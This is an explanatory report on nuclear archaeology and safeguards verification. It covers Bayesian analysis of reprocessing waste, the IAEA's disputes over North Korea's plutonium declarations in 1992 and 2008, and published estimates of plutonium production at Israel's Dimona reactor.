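A single batch with a burnup of 2.5 would give the same first ratio, 2.5, but a second ratio of 6.25. An inspector who measured only the first ratio would miss the low-burnup batch. That batch is of most military interest because its plutonium contains more plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers want.

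Each extra batch in a mixture adds two unknowns, its burnup and age, and usually a third, its share of the mixture. Measuring more ratios helps only if they depend on those unknowns in different ways.

### Weighing possible histories

Analysts can simulate the waste that a given operating history would leave, but they can't run the calculation backwards from the waste to the history. Instead they use Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities with evidence. They start with plausible histories, simulate the waste from each, and give more weight to those that fit the measurements:

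P(history | waste) ∝ P(waste | history) × P(history)

The last term, called the prior, is how probable the history seemed before anyone measured the waste. The middle term is how probable the measurements would be if that history were true. Analysts multiply the two for each history, then scale the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a state declares that it reprocessed one reactor core (history A), but inspectors suspect that it reprocessed two (history B). Simulations predict an isotope ratio of 0.90 for A and 1.025 for B. The laboratory measures 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A's prediction is two standard deviations away, and B's only half of one. On a normal bell curve, the relative fits are:

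A: e^(−2²/2) ≈ 0.135

B: e^(−0.5²/2) ≈ 0.882

If the inspectors had thought A and B equally likely, B's probability is now 0.882 / (0.882 + 0.135), or 87 percent. If they had trusted the state enough to give A a 90 percent chance, B's probability is now only 42 percent. A second, independent ratio with the same fits to A and B would raise it to 83 percent. Good measurements can therefore overcome a mistaken prior, but several may be needed.

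The calculation divides the probability only among the histories that someone has thought to include. If the state had reprocessed three cores, the inspectors could still become confident in B. Analysis of one tank also cannot detect a campaign whose waste went into another.

In real applications, burnup and age vary continuously. A computer tests thousands of combinations, concentrating on those that fit well. Full reactor simulations are too slow to run for every combination, so researchers run a few hundred and train a faster statistical model to predict the results.

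### Three reactor types and two batches

Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, tested the method on simulated waste from three types of reactor: a graphite reactor modelled on North Korea's at Yongbyon, a pressurised light-water reactor and a heavy-water reactor. They created 200 unmixed samples for each type and assumed a 10 percent error in every isotope ratio.

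The method identified the right reactor in 598 of the 600 cases. It misidentified one light-water reactor as a heavy-water reactor, and the other case was a tie. It also estimated burnup, time since irradiation, initial enrichment and power density. In 573 cases, all four true values fell within the method's 95 percent ranges, which were mostly much narrower than its starting ranges.

These scores are excellent, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers generated the samples with the same fast models they used to analyse them, so the test could not reveal a mistake in those models. They had also set a different expected range of power densities for each reactor type in the analysis.

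Mixtures were harder to analyse. The team simulated waste from two batches of light-water reactor fuel in 190 combinations of burnup, age and mixing proportion. The method usually recovered the burnup and age of both batches if both had high burnup, around 40 megawatt-days per kilogram. It mostly failed if both had low burnup, 1.5 and 3. In those cases it could show with 99 percent probability that burnup was below 15, but that range is far too wide to distinguish a weapons campaign from a civilian one. It also sometimes failed when a low-burnup batch made up only a small part of the mixture, as it would if a state hid a small military campaign in a large civilian programme.

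### Simulated waste from North Korea

Yongbyon is a demanding case because all its fuel had low burnup. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulated waste from the reactor's operation between 1986 and 2018. Outsiders don't know whether the operators removed the first core during a shutdown in 1989 or left it in place until 1994. The researchers simulated both possibilities, with six cores in total if the operators replaced the first core in 1989 and five if they didn't. They assumed that all the waste was in one tank.

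They chose eight new isotope ratios that respond better to low burnup, and assumed errors of 5 percent. Then they analysed the five-core waste with three different priors:

- With narrow priors based on current knowledge of the reactor, the waste was consistent with the expected burnups but said little more about most of them.
- With wider priors, the results for all five cores peaked at the true burnups.
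- With priors that put every burnup too high, the results piled up at the lower limit, a sign that something was wrong and in which direction.

The last result matters most for checking a declaration, because a state hiding plutonium would be more likely to declare burnups that were too low. The results should then cluster at the upper limit, though the researchers did not test this.

The method could not recover the cores' ages, even with the wide priors. The waste might therefore be evidence that a campaign took place but not of when it did. The method also had to estimate ten unknowns, a burnup and an age for each of five cores, from only eight ratios. The ratios alone could not determine all ten, so the result depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

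To count the cores, the team compared how well a five-core model and a six-core model predicted ratios left out of the fit. The correct model predicted them better in both simulated cases. The team did not consider that operators might have replaced only part of the core in 1989.

The effect on the plutonium total was small. Before using evidence from the waste, and treating both histories as equally likely, Jung and colleagues estimated 81 ± 3 kg. With that evidence, the estimate became 79 ± 2 kg when the true history had five cores, and 83 ± 3 kg when it had six. The rule of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day gives about 78 and 84 kg for the two histories, a difference of less than one significant quantity. The number of cores still matters because it affects how much plutonium North Korea could have separated by the early 1990s.

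### First tests on measured data

Almost all of these results come from simulations, but *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste* (Figueroa and Goettsche, 2021) describes initial tests with an international database of used-fuel measurements and with samples of reprocessing liquid measured at a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe.

At a meeting of the German Physical Society (DPG) in March 2026, Jung reported that he had correctly reconstructed the operation of a Magnox-type graphite reactor and a light-water reactor from data in the same database. According to DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), he called these the first steps towards validation. They are an advance because real measurements can expose errors in the reactor models, but used fuel of known origin is much simpler than the contents of an old waste tank.

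Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of measurements the method needs and make its error margins more trustworthy. DPG's *Nuclear Archeology* (2025) describes work by Unruh and Göttsche in which neural networks, trained on simulated Yongbyon waste, needed fewer isotope ratios without losing accuracy. Their later work, in DPG's *An Overview of Physics and Disarmament Research in Germany* (2026), checks whether a network's stated ranges contain the true value as often as they should. A 95 percent range that contained it only 70 percent of the time would lead inspectors to accuse honest states. The 2024 study did well on this point, as its ranges contained the true burnup in 586 of 600 cases, or 98 percent.

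### Combining waste with other evidence

In *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, Göttsche argues that inspectors should analyse all the available evidence together: measurements of existing stocks, samples from reactors, waste analysis, and records of production and losses. A state that falsified its logs would then have to make them consistent with both the graphite samples and the waste.

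He illustrates this with a hypothetical state that declares a single campaign in a heavy-water reactor. The campaign ended ten years ago with a burnup of 1.8 megawatt-days per kilogram (MWd/kg), and its plutonium was 92 percent plutonium-239. The state has hidden a campaign from 30 years ago, which had a burnup of 0.8 MWd/kg and produced plutonium better suited to weapons, with 96 percent plutonium-239. Waste from the two campaigns is mixed in the same tank in a ratio of 40 to 60.

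The analysis used five isotopes, each with an assumed error of 5 percent. The first run did not use the declaration and allowed any burnup from 0 to 3 and any age up to 50 years, but it still recovered both campaigns. The second run treated the declared campaign as roughly true, which it was, and the uncertainty about the hidden campaign fell by 30 to 50 percent.

Göttsche calls this case very simplified. The analysis assumed two campaigns and estimated only the characteristics of the second. In practice, inspectors would also have to determine whether a second campaign had taken place. The hidden campaign had also left a large share of the waste, and one that left a smaller share would be harder to find.

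Waste analysis must also be supplemented with evidence about uranium. Göttsche uses rough figures for North Korea of 35 kg of plutonium, uncertain by 10 percent, and 750 kg of HEU, uncertain by 20 percent. Together these uncertainties amount to material for about seven warheads. HEU accounts for six of them, so even a perfect plutonium estimate would leave most of the uncertainty.

Analysts can link estimates of plutonium and HEU production by simulating the whole fuel cycle, following uranium from the mine through reactors, reprocessing and enrichment. They vary the unknowns, such as how much of the time a reactor ran, and keep the combinations that fit the evidence. *Assessing Pakistan's Fissile Material Production* (Schalz, Branger and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where this link matters. Pakistan reportedly lacks natural uranium, yet has built three new plutonium-producing reactors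 and expanded its reprocessing. It may be reusing uranium recovered from its reactor fuel, in which case separate estimates for reactors and enrichment plants would miss the connection.

Schalz and Göttsche have also proposed using reactor waste to learn how much uranium-234 was in a country's natural uranium, according to DPG. Uncertainty about this amount is a major weakness of the tails test for HEU. They modelled part of Russia's military fuel cycle to see whether the idea would help. The method would presumably work only if the reactors and enrichment plants had used uranium from the same sources.

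Inspectors must also check how much nuclear material a state says it has lost to waste. This amount can be very uncertain even if the state is honest. Göttsche notes that one waste disposal site at Hanford may have received 150 kg of plutonium, although earlier estimates were 27 kg.

### What a field exercise would have to show

The closest work to a field exercise so far has used paper records. *Reconstructing nuclear histories* (Kretzschmar and Göttsche, 2023) studied the archives of a civilian programme in Karlsruhe that had two heavy-water reactors and a pilot reprocessing plant. *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives* (Göttsche, 2024) continued the work by comparing the reactors' operating data with radioactivity measurements taken during decommissioning. This work realistically tests whether records are consistent with one another, but it doesn't test the waste method.

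A convincing test of that method would resemble the blind trial of graphite sampling at Trawsfynydd. An operator would provide a tank of waste from several known campaigns, with a declaration that might omit one of them. The analysts would judge whether the declaration was complete and estimate the plutonium total before seeing the real records. At least one declaration should omit a small, low-burnup campaign, since the method has performed worst on those. Others should be complete, to measure how often the method raises a false alarm.

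Sampling may be as difficult as the analysis. In old American tanks, some of the waste is sludge or solids stuck in hard-to-reach places, so one sample may not represent the whole tank. Göttsche noted that European countries keep their liquid waste in a chemical form that is easier to measure. Judging by past progress, he thought it would take at least another decade to fully develop and test the methods of nuclear archaeology.

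## A disputed declaration: North Korea in 1992 and 2008

In 1992 IAEA inspectors compared plutonium from a North Korean reprocessing plant with the plant's waste, and the two did not match. Something in North Korea's declaration was wrong, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing from it. In 2008 North Korea declared a larger total and handed over thousands of pages of operating records, then refused to let anyone take samples.

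### About 100 grams from one campaign

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and started a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon the following year. Its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, so the reactor had run for about six years without inspections. North Korea filed its initial report on 4 May.

*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that North Korea declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium. The country said it had obtained the plutonium by reprocessing a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. The rods reportedly held about 130 grams, of which the plant recovered 90. Albright calculates that there were about 70 such rods, out of roughly 8,000 in a full core.

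The reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory, was 180 metres long and six storeys high, a very large building for separating 90 grams of plutonium. North Korean officials said they had gone straight from laboratory experiments to an industrial plant, as they often did in other industries. They also said their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

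### Dating the dust

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes where staff had handled freshly purified plutonium. The dust contained plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years, so the IAEA could date the last purification from the americium that had built up. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the age in years is roughly:

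t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A)

A is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If all the dust had come from one campaign in 1990, every sample should have given about the same age. The results suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The method could not give a total, because A is the same for a microgram of plutonium as for a kilogram.

Two other findings contradicted the declaration. Plutonium left in the waste and the glove boxes should have had the same mix of isotopes as the finished product, but its share of plutonium-240 was different, so other fuel had probably gone through the plant. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been in use for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed, which meant it had contained more plutonium.

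North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiments had become mixed with the newer waste. It also said the control rods had weakened the neutron flux on one side of the core, and that the agency had not allowed for the resulting uneven irradiation. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies. But the explanations could not account for the glove box measurements, and North Korea produced few operating records to support them.

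Inspectors considered whether North Korea had reprocessed more research reactor fuel than it declared, which would have added at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, or many more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which would have yielded several kilograms. The agency told North Korea in January 1993 that it could not rule out either possibility.

### The special inspection

Analyzing the plant's waste could have narrowed this range. In the autumn of 1992, IAEA member states gave the agency information about two possible waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared.

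One of the two sites was a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. Agency officials had visited it on 14 September and seen a single-storey building under military control. Albright describes older satellite photographs that showed two storeys and trenches that might have held pipes from the laboratory. Someone had later piled earth against the lower storey. The other site looked like the outdoor waste stores beside Soviet research reactors elsewhere, until North Korea covered it with soil and landscaped it.

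Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993, and the Board of Governors backed him on 25 February. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect, but still did not open the sites.

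North Korea's letters and public statement appear in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). They make several arguments:

- The sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work.
- The agency was relying on intelligence "fabricated" by the United States, a hostile power.
- If North Korea opened one military site, the United States would demand another.
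- The United States and South Korea had just resumed a large military exercise, Team Spirit, while nobody was inspecting American bases in the South.
- The agency had taken a technical dispute to its member states when consultations could have settled it.

A government that feared attack had some reason not to show its military sites to inspectors who were using its enemy's photographs. But the safeguards agreement had no exemption for military sites, and Blix offered to discuss ways of limiting what inspectors would learn about them. North Korea had also invited agency officials in May 1992 to visit any site they liked, declared or not, but withdrew the offer once they named these two. The refusal was suspicious, but inspectors could not tell from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

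### The fuel rods of 1994

The fuel still in the reactor was another source of evidence. North Korea said that almost all of it had been there since 1986. American officials knew that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, possibly long enough to replace half the core or more.

Albright estimated how much plutonium that fuel could have contained. The IAEA's samples were slightly more than 97.5 percent plutonium-239, which implies a low burnup and about 0.285 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel. The full core weighed about 50 tonnes:

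Half the core: 25 × 0.285 ≈ 7 kg

The whole core: 50 × 0.285 ≈ 14 kg

He concluded that North Korea might have separated between 6 and 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

Measuring the rods' burnup could have tested this, because a rod loaded in 1986 would normally have a higher burnup than one loaded in the same place in 1989. The IAEA therefore asked to select a few hundred rods from specific positions as they came out of the reactor.

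North Korea started unloading fuel rods from its reactor in May 1994 without waiting for the agency's arrangements. It let inspectors watch but not select any rods. It offered to let them sample the rods later from the storage pond, where nobody would know which part of the core a rod had come from. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that the agency was about to lose its chance to check for diversion.

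North Korea had told the IAEA that unloading the fuel rods would take two months. It finished most of the work in less than one, working around the clock with a second unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. On 2 June the IAEA said it could no longer select the rods it needed to measure. Recording the rods' positions would have taken North Korea little effort, so it probably meant to prevent the measurement.

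Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel held 25 kg of plutonium, plus or minus 8 kg. Under an agreement with the United States later that year, North Korea froze its plutonium production and kept the fuel in storage under inspection. The agreement collapsed after 2002, and North Korea reprocessed the fuel in 2003.

### Produced, separated and put into weapons

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it promised a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear activities. In return it would receive fuel oil, and the United States would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

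It submitted the declaration on 26 June 2008, and the main figures reached the public through the press. Daily NK's *26kg of plutonium used for product* and Ha (2008), in *Pyongyang Used 26 Kgs of Plutonium for Nuke Bombs*, both relay a report in a Japanese newspaper, Tokyo Shimbun:

| Declared plutonium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Produced in the reactor | 38.5 |
| Still in used fuel | 7.5 |
| Separated from fuel | 31 |
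| Of the separated plutonium: put into weapons | 26 |
| Of the separated plutonium: used in the 2006 test | 2 |
| Of the separated plutonium: lost to waste | 2 |

The last three figures add up to 30 kg, not 31, perhaps because of rounding. Global Security Newswire's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium* gives the separated amount as 30.8 kg.

Published accounts often confuse the plutonium North Korea produced with the plutonium it separated. North Korea had already mentioned about 30 kg in late 2007, and some reports took this for its total production. Albright, Brannan and Shire (2008), in *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration*, explain that the figure apparently referred to separated plutonium. Crail (2008), in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, reports that North Korea declared about 37 kg produced, while the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*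 (2013) gives the same 37 kg as separated. The amounts in the two categories differ by almost one significant quantity.

American estimates were mostly higher. An intelligence report in August 2007 put production before the 2006 test at up to 50 kg. By May 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*, the range had reportedly become 35 to 40 kg at the low end and 50 to 60 kg at the high end.

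A later simulation also suggests a higher figure. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) models each period of reactor operation, and its results up to July 2007 total 52.5 ± 6 kg of plutonium. That is 14 kg more than North Korea declared, even assuming no secret fuel discharge in 1989.

Part of the disagreement is about the reactor's average power. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the 7.5 kg declared in the last load of fuel implies an average of about 11 megawatts between June 2005 and July 2007. The simulation assumed between 14 and 20 megawatts and gave an estimate of 12.1 kg. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who had visited Yongbyon, also gave 12 kg in a report published by the Nautilus Institute (2008). But Albright told Global Security Newswire that the load should hold 6 to 7 kg,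 slightly less than North Korea declared. The outside estimates differ too widely to show that the declared figure is false.

North Korea declared that it had used 2 kg of plutonium in its 2006 test. Albright called this figure "the most puzzling thing in the entire declaration" because he had estimated 5 kg. A state hiding plutonium would be expected to exaggerate how much it had used, but understating the amount made North Korea's remaining stock look larger. The figure is therefore a reason to doubt the declaration's accuracy but not a sign of concealment.

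### What the records could settle

North Korea handed over the records on 8 May 2008, before it submitted the declaration. Dawn reported 18,822 pages in 314 volumes. They included daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. Sung Kim, the American diplomat who collected them, said they "appear to be a complete set", according to The Washington Times (2008).

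Genuine logs would have resolved the argument about the reactor's power. Analysts could have calculated the plutonium produced each day, then compared the total with the fuel entering the reprocessing plant and the product leaving it. South Africa's records had allowed a similar check. Hecker thought verification could give a "high degree of confidence" in the production total if North Korea cooperated. Inspectors would also need to analyse the waste and measure the plutonium stuck in the plant's equipment.

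The records could not show whether North Korea had told the truth about the early years. The U.S. State Department expected them to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns", presumably those in 1990, 2003 and 2005. If so, North Korea was repeating its claim of a single early campaign, which americium measurements had contradicted in 1992. The records also covered only two facilities, neither of which enriched uranium.

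### Enriched uranium on the pages

In June 2008 the Washington Post reported that American analysts had found traces of HEU on the pages, according to a summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 June, 2008* (2008). They had already found enriched uranium on aluminium tubes that North Korea supplied in 2007 to prove it was not using such tubes for enrichment.

The traces did not prove that North Korea had made HEU. The Congressional Research Service notes that the tubes could have been contaminated before they arrived in the country. The documents might also have picked up dust from imported centrifuges. Pakistan's president wrote that the scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen of them.

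The age of the uranium could help decide between these explanations. According to Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), the Defense Intelligence Agency believed one particle came from uranium enriched in mid-2004, but American intelligence agencies disagreed. Dating such a particle is extremely difficult because a grain of weapon-grade uranium oxide one micrometre across would contain only about 1,500 atoms of thorium-230 after four years.

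North Korea's 2008 declaration package included a letter denying that the country had, or would ever have, a highly enriched uranium programme. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. It said the plant made low-enriched uranium for a power reactor, which would not strictly contradict the letter. American intelligence judged that North Korea could not have built the plant in less than 20 months without earlier work or outside help. The 2008 declaration was therefore probably incomplete, even if every plutonium figure in it was right.

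### The argument over samples

The United States wanted an agreed verification protocol before it took North Korea off the terrorism list. North Korea objected in August 2008 and stopped disabling its plants. In a statement excerpted in *Here We Go 'Round The Mulberry Bush* (Pollack 2008), North Korea argued that no agreement made removal from the list conditional on verification. It accused Washington of wanting to carry out a "house search", as in Iraq.

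North Korea was right that the agreements did not require a verification protocol at that stage, as the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* confirms. But it had promised a complete and correct declaration, and the other governments could hardly accept one without some way to check it. Pollack, an American arms control analyst, found it hard to explain how negotiators had neglected verification for so long.

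American negotiators went to Pyongyang in early October. On 11 October the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008) announced agreement on "scientific procedures, including sampling and forensic activities". Inspectors could visit all declared facilities, but undeclared sites only by mutual consent, so North Korea could still have kept them out of the two suspected waste sites. The United States removed North Korea from the terrorism list the same day. Klingner (2008), in *North Korea Nuclear Verification*, asked whether Washington had "blinked", since it had done this before anyone had published the terms.

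A month later North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. AFP's *Pyongyang says it never agreed to nuclear sampling* (2008) reports that it would allow visits, document checks and interviews only at Yongbyon, and only after it received all the promised energy aid. Its complaint about aid had some basis. Crail reports that the other countries had delivered about 550,000 of the promised million tonnes of fuel oil or its equivalent, while North Korea had removed about 5,000 of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods.

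The commitment to sampling had apparently been only verbal. At talks in Beijing in December, China proposed vaguer wording, such as "scientific verification procedures", but North Korea rejected that too, and the meeting ended on 11 December without a protocol. Some officials thought North Korea was holding out for more in return. Gary Samore, a former White House official, had predicted in November that it would allow sampling "if the price is right". His prediction was never tested, because North Korea expelled the international monitors in April 2009, tested a second nuclear device in May and said that it had reprocessed the remaining fuel by the end of August.

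### What samples of the graphite could show

Albright had supported the October deal mainly because he understood that it would give inspectors access to the reactor's graphite, which North Korea had never replaced.

Samples taken in 2008 could have provided a good test of the declared total. If the method had been as accurate as it was at Trawsfynydd, where the standard error was 5.2 percent, an estimate of 52.5 kg would have had a standard error of about 2.7 kg. The 14 kg gap between the simulation and the declaration is about five times as large.

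De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt worked out how to choose isotopes for this reactor. They define a sensitivity factor, S, as the percentage change in an isotope ratio for a 1 percent change in fluence. The error in the fluence is then:

Error in fluence = error in ratio / S

For boron, S equals σΦ in the earlier formula. When half the boron-10 is gone, S is about 0.7, so a 1 percent error in the ratio produces a 1.4 percent error in the fluence. When nine-tenths is gone, S is 2.3, and the same ratio error produces only a 0.4 percent error. The fluence estimate therefore becomes more precise as the boron-10 is depleted, until too little is left to measure.

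Graphite samples would be less decisive now. The study estimates that the reactor had made 77 kg of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9 kg. At the Trawsfynydd accuracy, sampling would give a 95 percent range of about 8 kg either way. That is only slightly narrower, but it would be based on measurements instead of assumptions about the reactor's power. To test the 2008 figure, analysts would also have to subtract the plutonium made since then. Graphite cannot show directly whether North Korea replaced the fuel in 1989, but simulations published in 2025 suggest that reprocessing waste might.

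### Estimates after the inspectors left

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that North Korea had 40.4 kg of plutonium metal in 2020, give or take 8 kg. They start with the 77 kg and subtract 10 percent for losses in reprocessing, another 10 percent for losses in making metal, and 22 kg for four nuclear tests. If North Korea replaced the whole core in 1989, their estimate rises to 45.7 kg. Hecker estimated 36.5 kg, give or take 11.5 kg.

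These figures are out of date, because the IAEA reported signs that the reactor was running again from July 2021. The simulation suggests that the reactor can make about 5.6 kg a year under realistic conditions.

HEU is now the larger uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the centrifuge plant Hecker saw could make 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. At that rate, it would take almost 19 years to produce the 750 kg that Göttsche used as a rough estimate in 2024. His figure therefore implies that North Korea has expanded the plant or has others, as American officials suspected in 2010. Inspectors have not been in the country since 2009, and in 2026 the IAEA still follows the programme mainly through satellite images, which cannot show how much uranium the centrifuges have enriched.

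## Estimating production without access: Israel's Dimona reactor

Israel has published no figure for its plutonium production, whereas North Korea gave inspectors one they could dispute. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and because it never joined the NPT, it has no duty to file an initial report. Its heavy-water reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, has run since the 1960s, and the IAEA does not inspect it. SIPRI notes that little is public about the reactor's power and operating history. Analysts have still estimated its plutonium output from its design, satellite images and one technician's account.

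### From power to plutonium

The calculation itself is simple. Albright (2015), in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, multiplies four quantities:

Plutonium in kilograms = P × C × D × K / 1,000

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and D is the number of days since it started. C is the capacity factor, the share of full output the reactor achieved over those days. K is the grams of plutonium made per megawatt-day, about 0.96 if Dimona runs on natural uranium. Albright then assumes that Israel reprocessed all the fuel and lost 2 to 4 percent of the plutonium in doing so.

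Take a reactor that runs at 70 megawatts for the equivalent of 270 full days a year:

70 × 270 × 0.96 / 1,000 ≈ 18.1 kg a year

After 50 years the reactor has made about 907 kg of plutonium. If its real power was 77 megawatts rather than 70, the total is 998 kg, and the analyst has missed 91 kg, more than 11 significant quantities. Because the terms multiply, a 10 percent error in any of them causes a 10 percent error in the total.

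The reactor's power is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Published figures range from 26 megawatts, which the IAEA still listed in 2021, to 150 megawatts. By comparison, Albright puts the capacity factor at 60 to 80 percent, since the operators apparently have to shut down the reactor to change its fuel.

Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from a one-day visit by two American scientists in May 1961. The site's director, Manes Pratt, told them the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, which implied it could run at about 40 megawatts. The visitors also recorded the dimensions of the fuel rods and the reactor vessel. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin built a computer model from those dimensions in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (2021), though they could not tell whether the Americans had checked any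 of them.

At 40 megawatts, the formula gives about 10 kg of plutonium a year. That is consistent with an early American intelligence estimate, listed in *Israel's nuclear weapons* (2016), that by the mid-1960s Dimona could make enough for "one or two weapons a year".

### Vanunu's account

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985. He worked partly in Machon 2, a building with six underground levels where staff separated plutonium and shaped it into weapon components. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about 60 photographs. He left Israel the following January, and The Sunday Times in London questioned him for four weeks before publishing his story on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

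*Revealed*, a front-page newspaper story (Hounam, 1986), reported that the plant at Dimona made 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs, and that the reactor was "probably" running at 150 megawatts. Scientists the newspaper consulted calculated that Israel had built 100 to 200 weapons, ten times the previous estimate.

The plutonium figure matches a count of the metal "buttons" that the plant produced. Vanunu said that staff made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, for about 34.6 weeks a year:

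9 × 0.130 × 34.6 ≈ 40.5 kg

His information about the power was much less direct. He said that Israel had raised it twice before he arrived, the second time "presumably" to about 150 megawatts. Running the formula backwards from 40 kg a year gives a similar figure, about 154 megawatts. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production* suggests that slightly more than 100 megawatts might have been enough if the reactor ran 300 days a year. But the reactor would then have had to produce about 1.3 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, well above the values calculated for Dimona.

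Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Aldermaston, interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific flaws in his story. He found the testimony "totally convincing" and said the flow rates Vanunu quoted confirmed the quantities of plutonium. Theodore Taylor, a former American weapon designer, studied the photographs and a transcript and thought they were consistent with producing ten weapons a year. Israel confirmed only that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. JTA's *Peres* (1986) reports that the prime minister, Shimon Peres, repeated Israel's usual statement that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region.

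### Twenty kilograms or forty

Later analysts agree with Barnaby that the information was genuine, but the flow rates do not settle the quantity. Vanunu reported that the liquid in one part of the plant contained 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium per litre, and that the plant ran around the clock for eight months a year. Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, took the average flow as 35 litres an hour, which gives about 36 kg a year and implies a reactor power of about 140 megawatts. Ten years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin treated 35 litres as a peak and used 20.9, which they read as the standard rate:

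0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 / 1,000 ≈ 21.2 kg a year

Both figures come from the same interview transcripts.

The amount of fuel needed is a better argument for the lower figure. Vanunu's numbers imply 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, so a plant making 20 kg a year had to dissolve about 51 tonnes of uranium. He also said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months. With three loads a year, the core must have held about 17 tonnes, twice as much as the 1961 design. This is possible because Vanunu described the rods as two inches (about 5 cm) thick, and rods of that width hold almost exactly twice as much uranium as the original 3.56 cm ones. To make 40 kg a year, the core would have had to hold 34 tonnes, unless the operators changed the fuel more often than he said.

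To explain the number of buttons, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that some contained plutonium recycled from older weapons, which Israel was replacing with new designs. Vanunu could have counted every button correctly without knowing where the plutonium came from. Other analysts had proposed that the plant was processing a backlog of old fuel, but Glaser and Miller doubted that a backlog could explain such high output for all eight years Vanunu was there.

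No satellite could have supplied the plutonium concentration or the time the fuel spent in the reactor. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, written soon after the story appeared, points out that the revelations were not entirely new but now came from an identifiable source. Vanunu was a good witness to the reprocessing plant where he worked, but a weaker one on the reactor's power and on the centrifuges and lasers that he said were enriching uranium in areas he could not enter. Barnaby and Taylor had good reason to believe him, but even an honest witness with accurate notes can leave the yearly total uncertain by a factor of two. The Sunday Times had only four weeks, while inspectors in South Africa could return to the plant's staff with new questions for years.

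### Why the totals differ

The estimates cover different periods as well as different powers:

| Estimate | Period | Assumed power (megawatts) | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Project | 1963–1994 | 26, then 70 from 1970, higher from 1977 | Up to 870 kg |
| Glaser and Miller, lowest case | To 2010 | Never above 40 | 465–500 kg |
| Glaser and Miller, main estimate | To 2010 | Peak of 70 or 140, depending on the scenario | 800 ± 125 kg |
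| Albright | To 2014 | 40–70 | 660 ± 115 kg |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, main estimate | 1964–2020 | 39, then 71 from 1971, 86 from 1977 | 830 ± 100 kg |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, no slowdown | 1964–2020 | As above | 1,070 kg |

The Wisconsin Project's estimate of 870 kg of plutonium by 1994 is high because it assumes that production continued at Vanunu's figure of 40 kg a year until the end of the period. The years at that rate account for about 700 kg of the total.

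Albright capped his estimate of the reactor's power at 70 megawatts. An American official had told him anonymously that this was the consensus among people in the government who had studied the evidence. He also allowed for more downtime than Glaser and Miller, who assumed 270 full-power days a year. A former head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had told him that plutonium was harder to produce than many people think.

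The later of the two main estimates that Glaser worked on in effect revises the earlier one downward. The earlier estimate was 800 kg of plutonium by 2010, and the later one was 830 kg by 2020. If the reactor had made 800 kg by 2010, even 10 kg a year after that would have brought the total to 900 kg by 2020.

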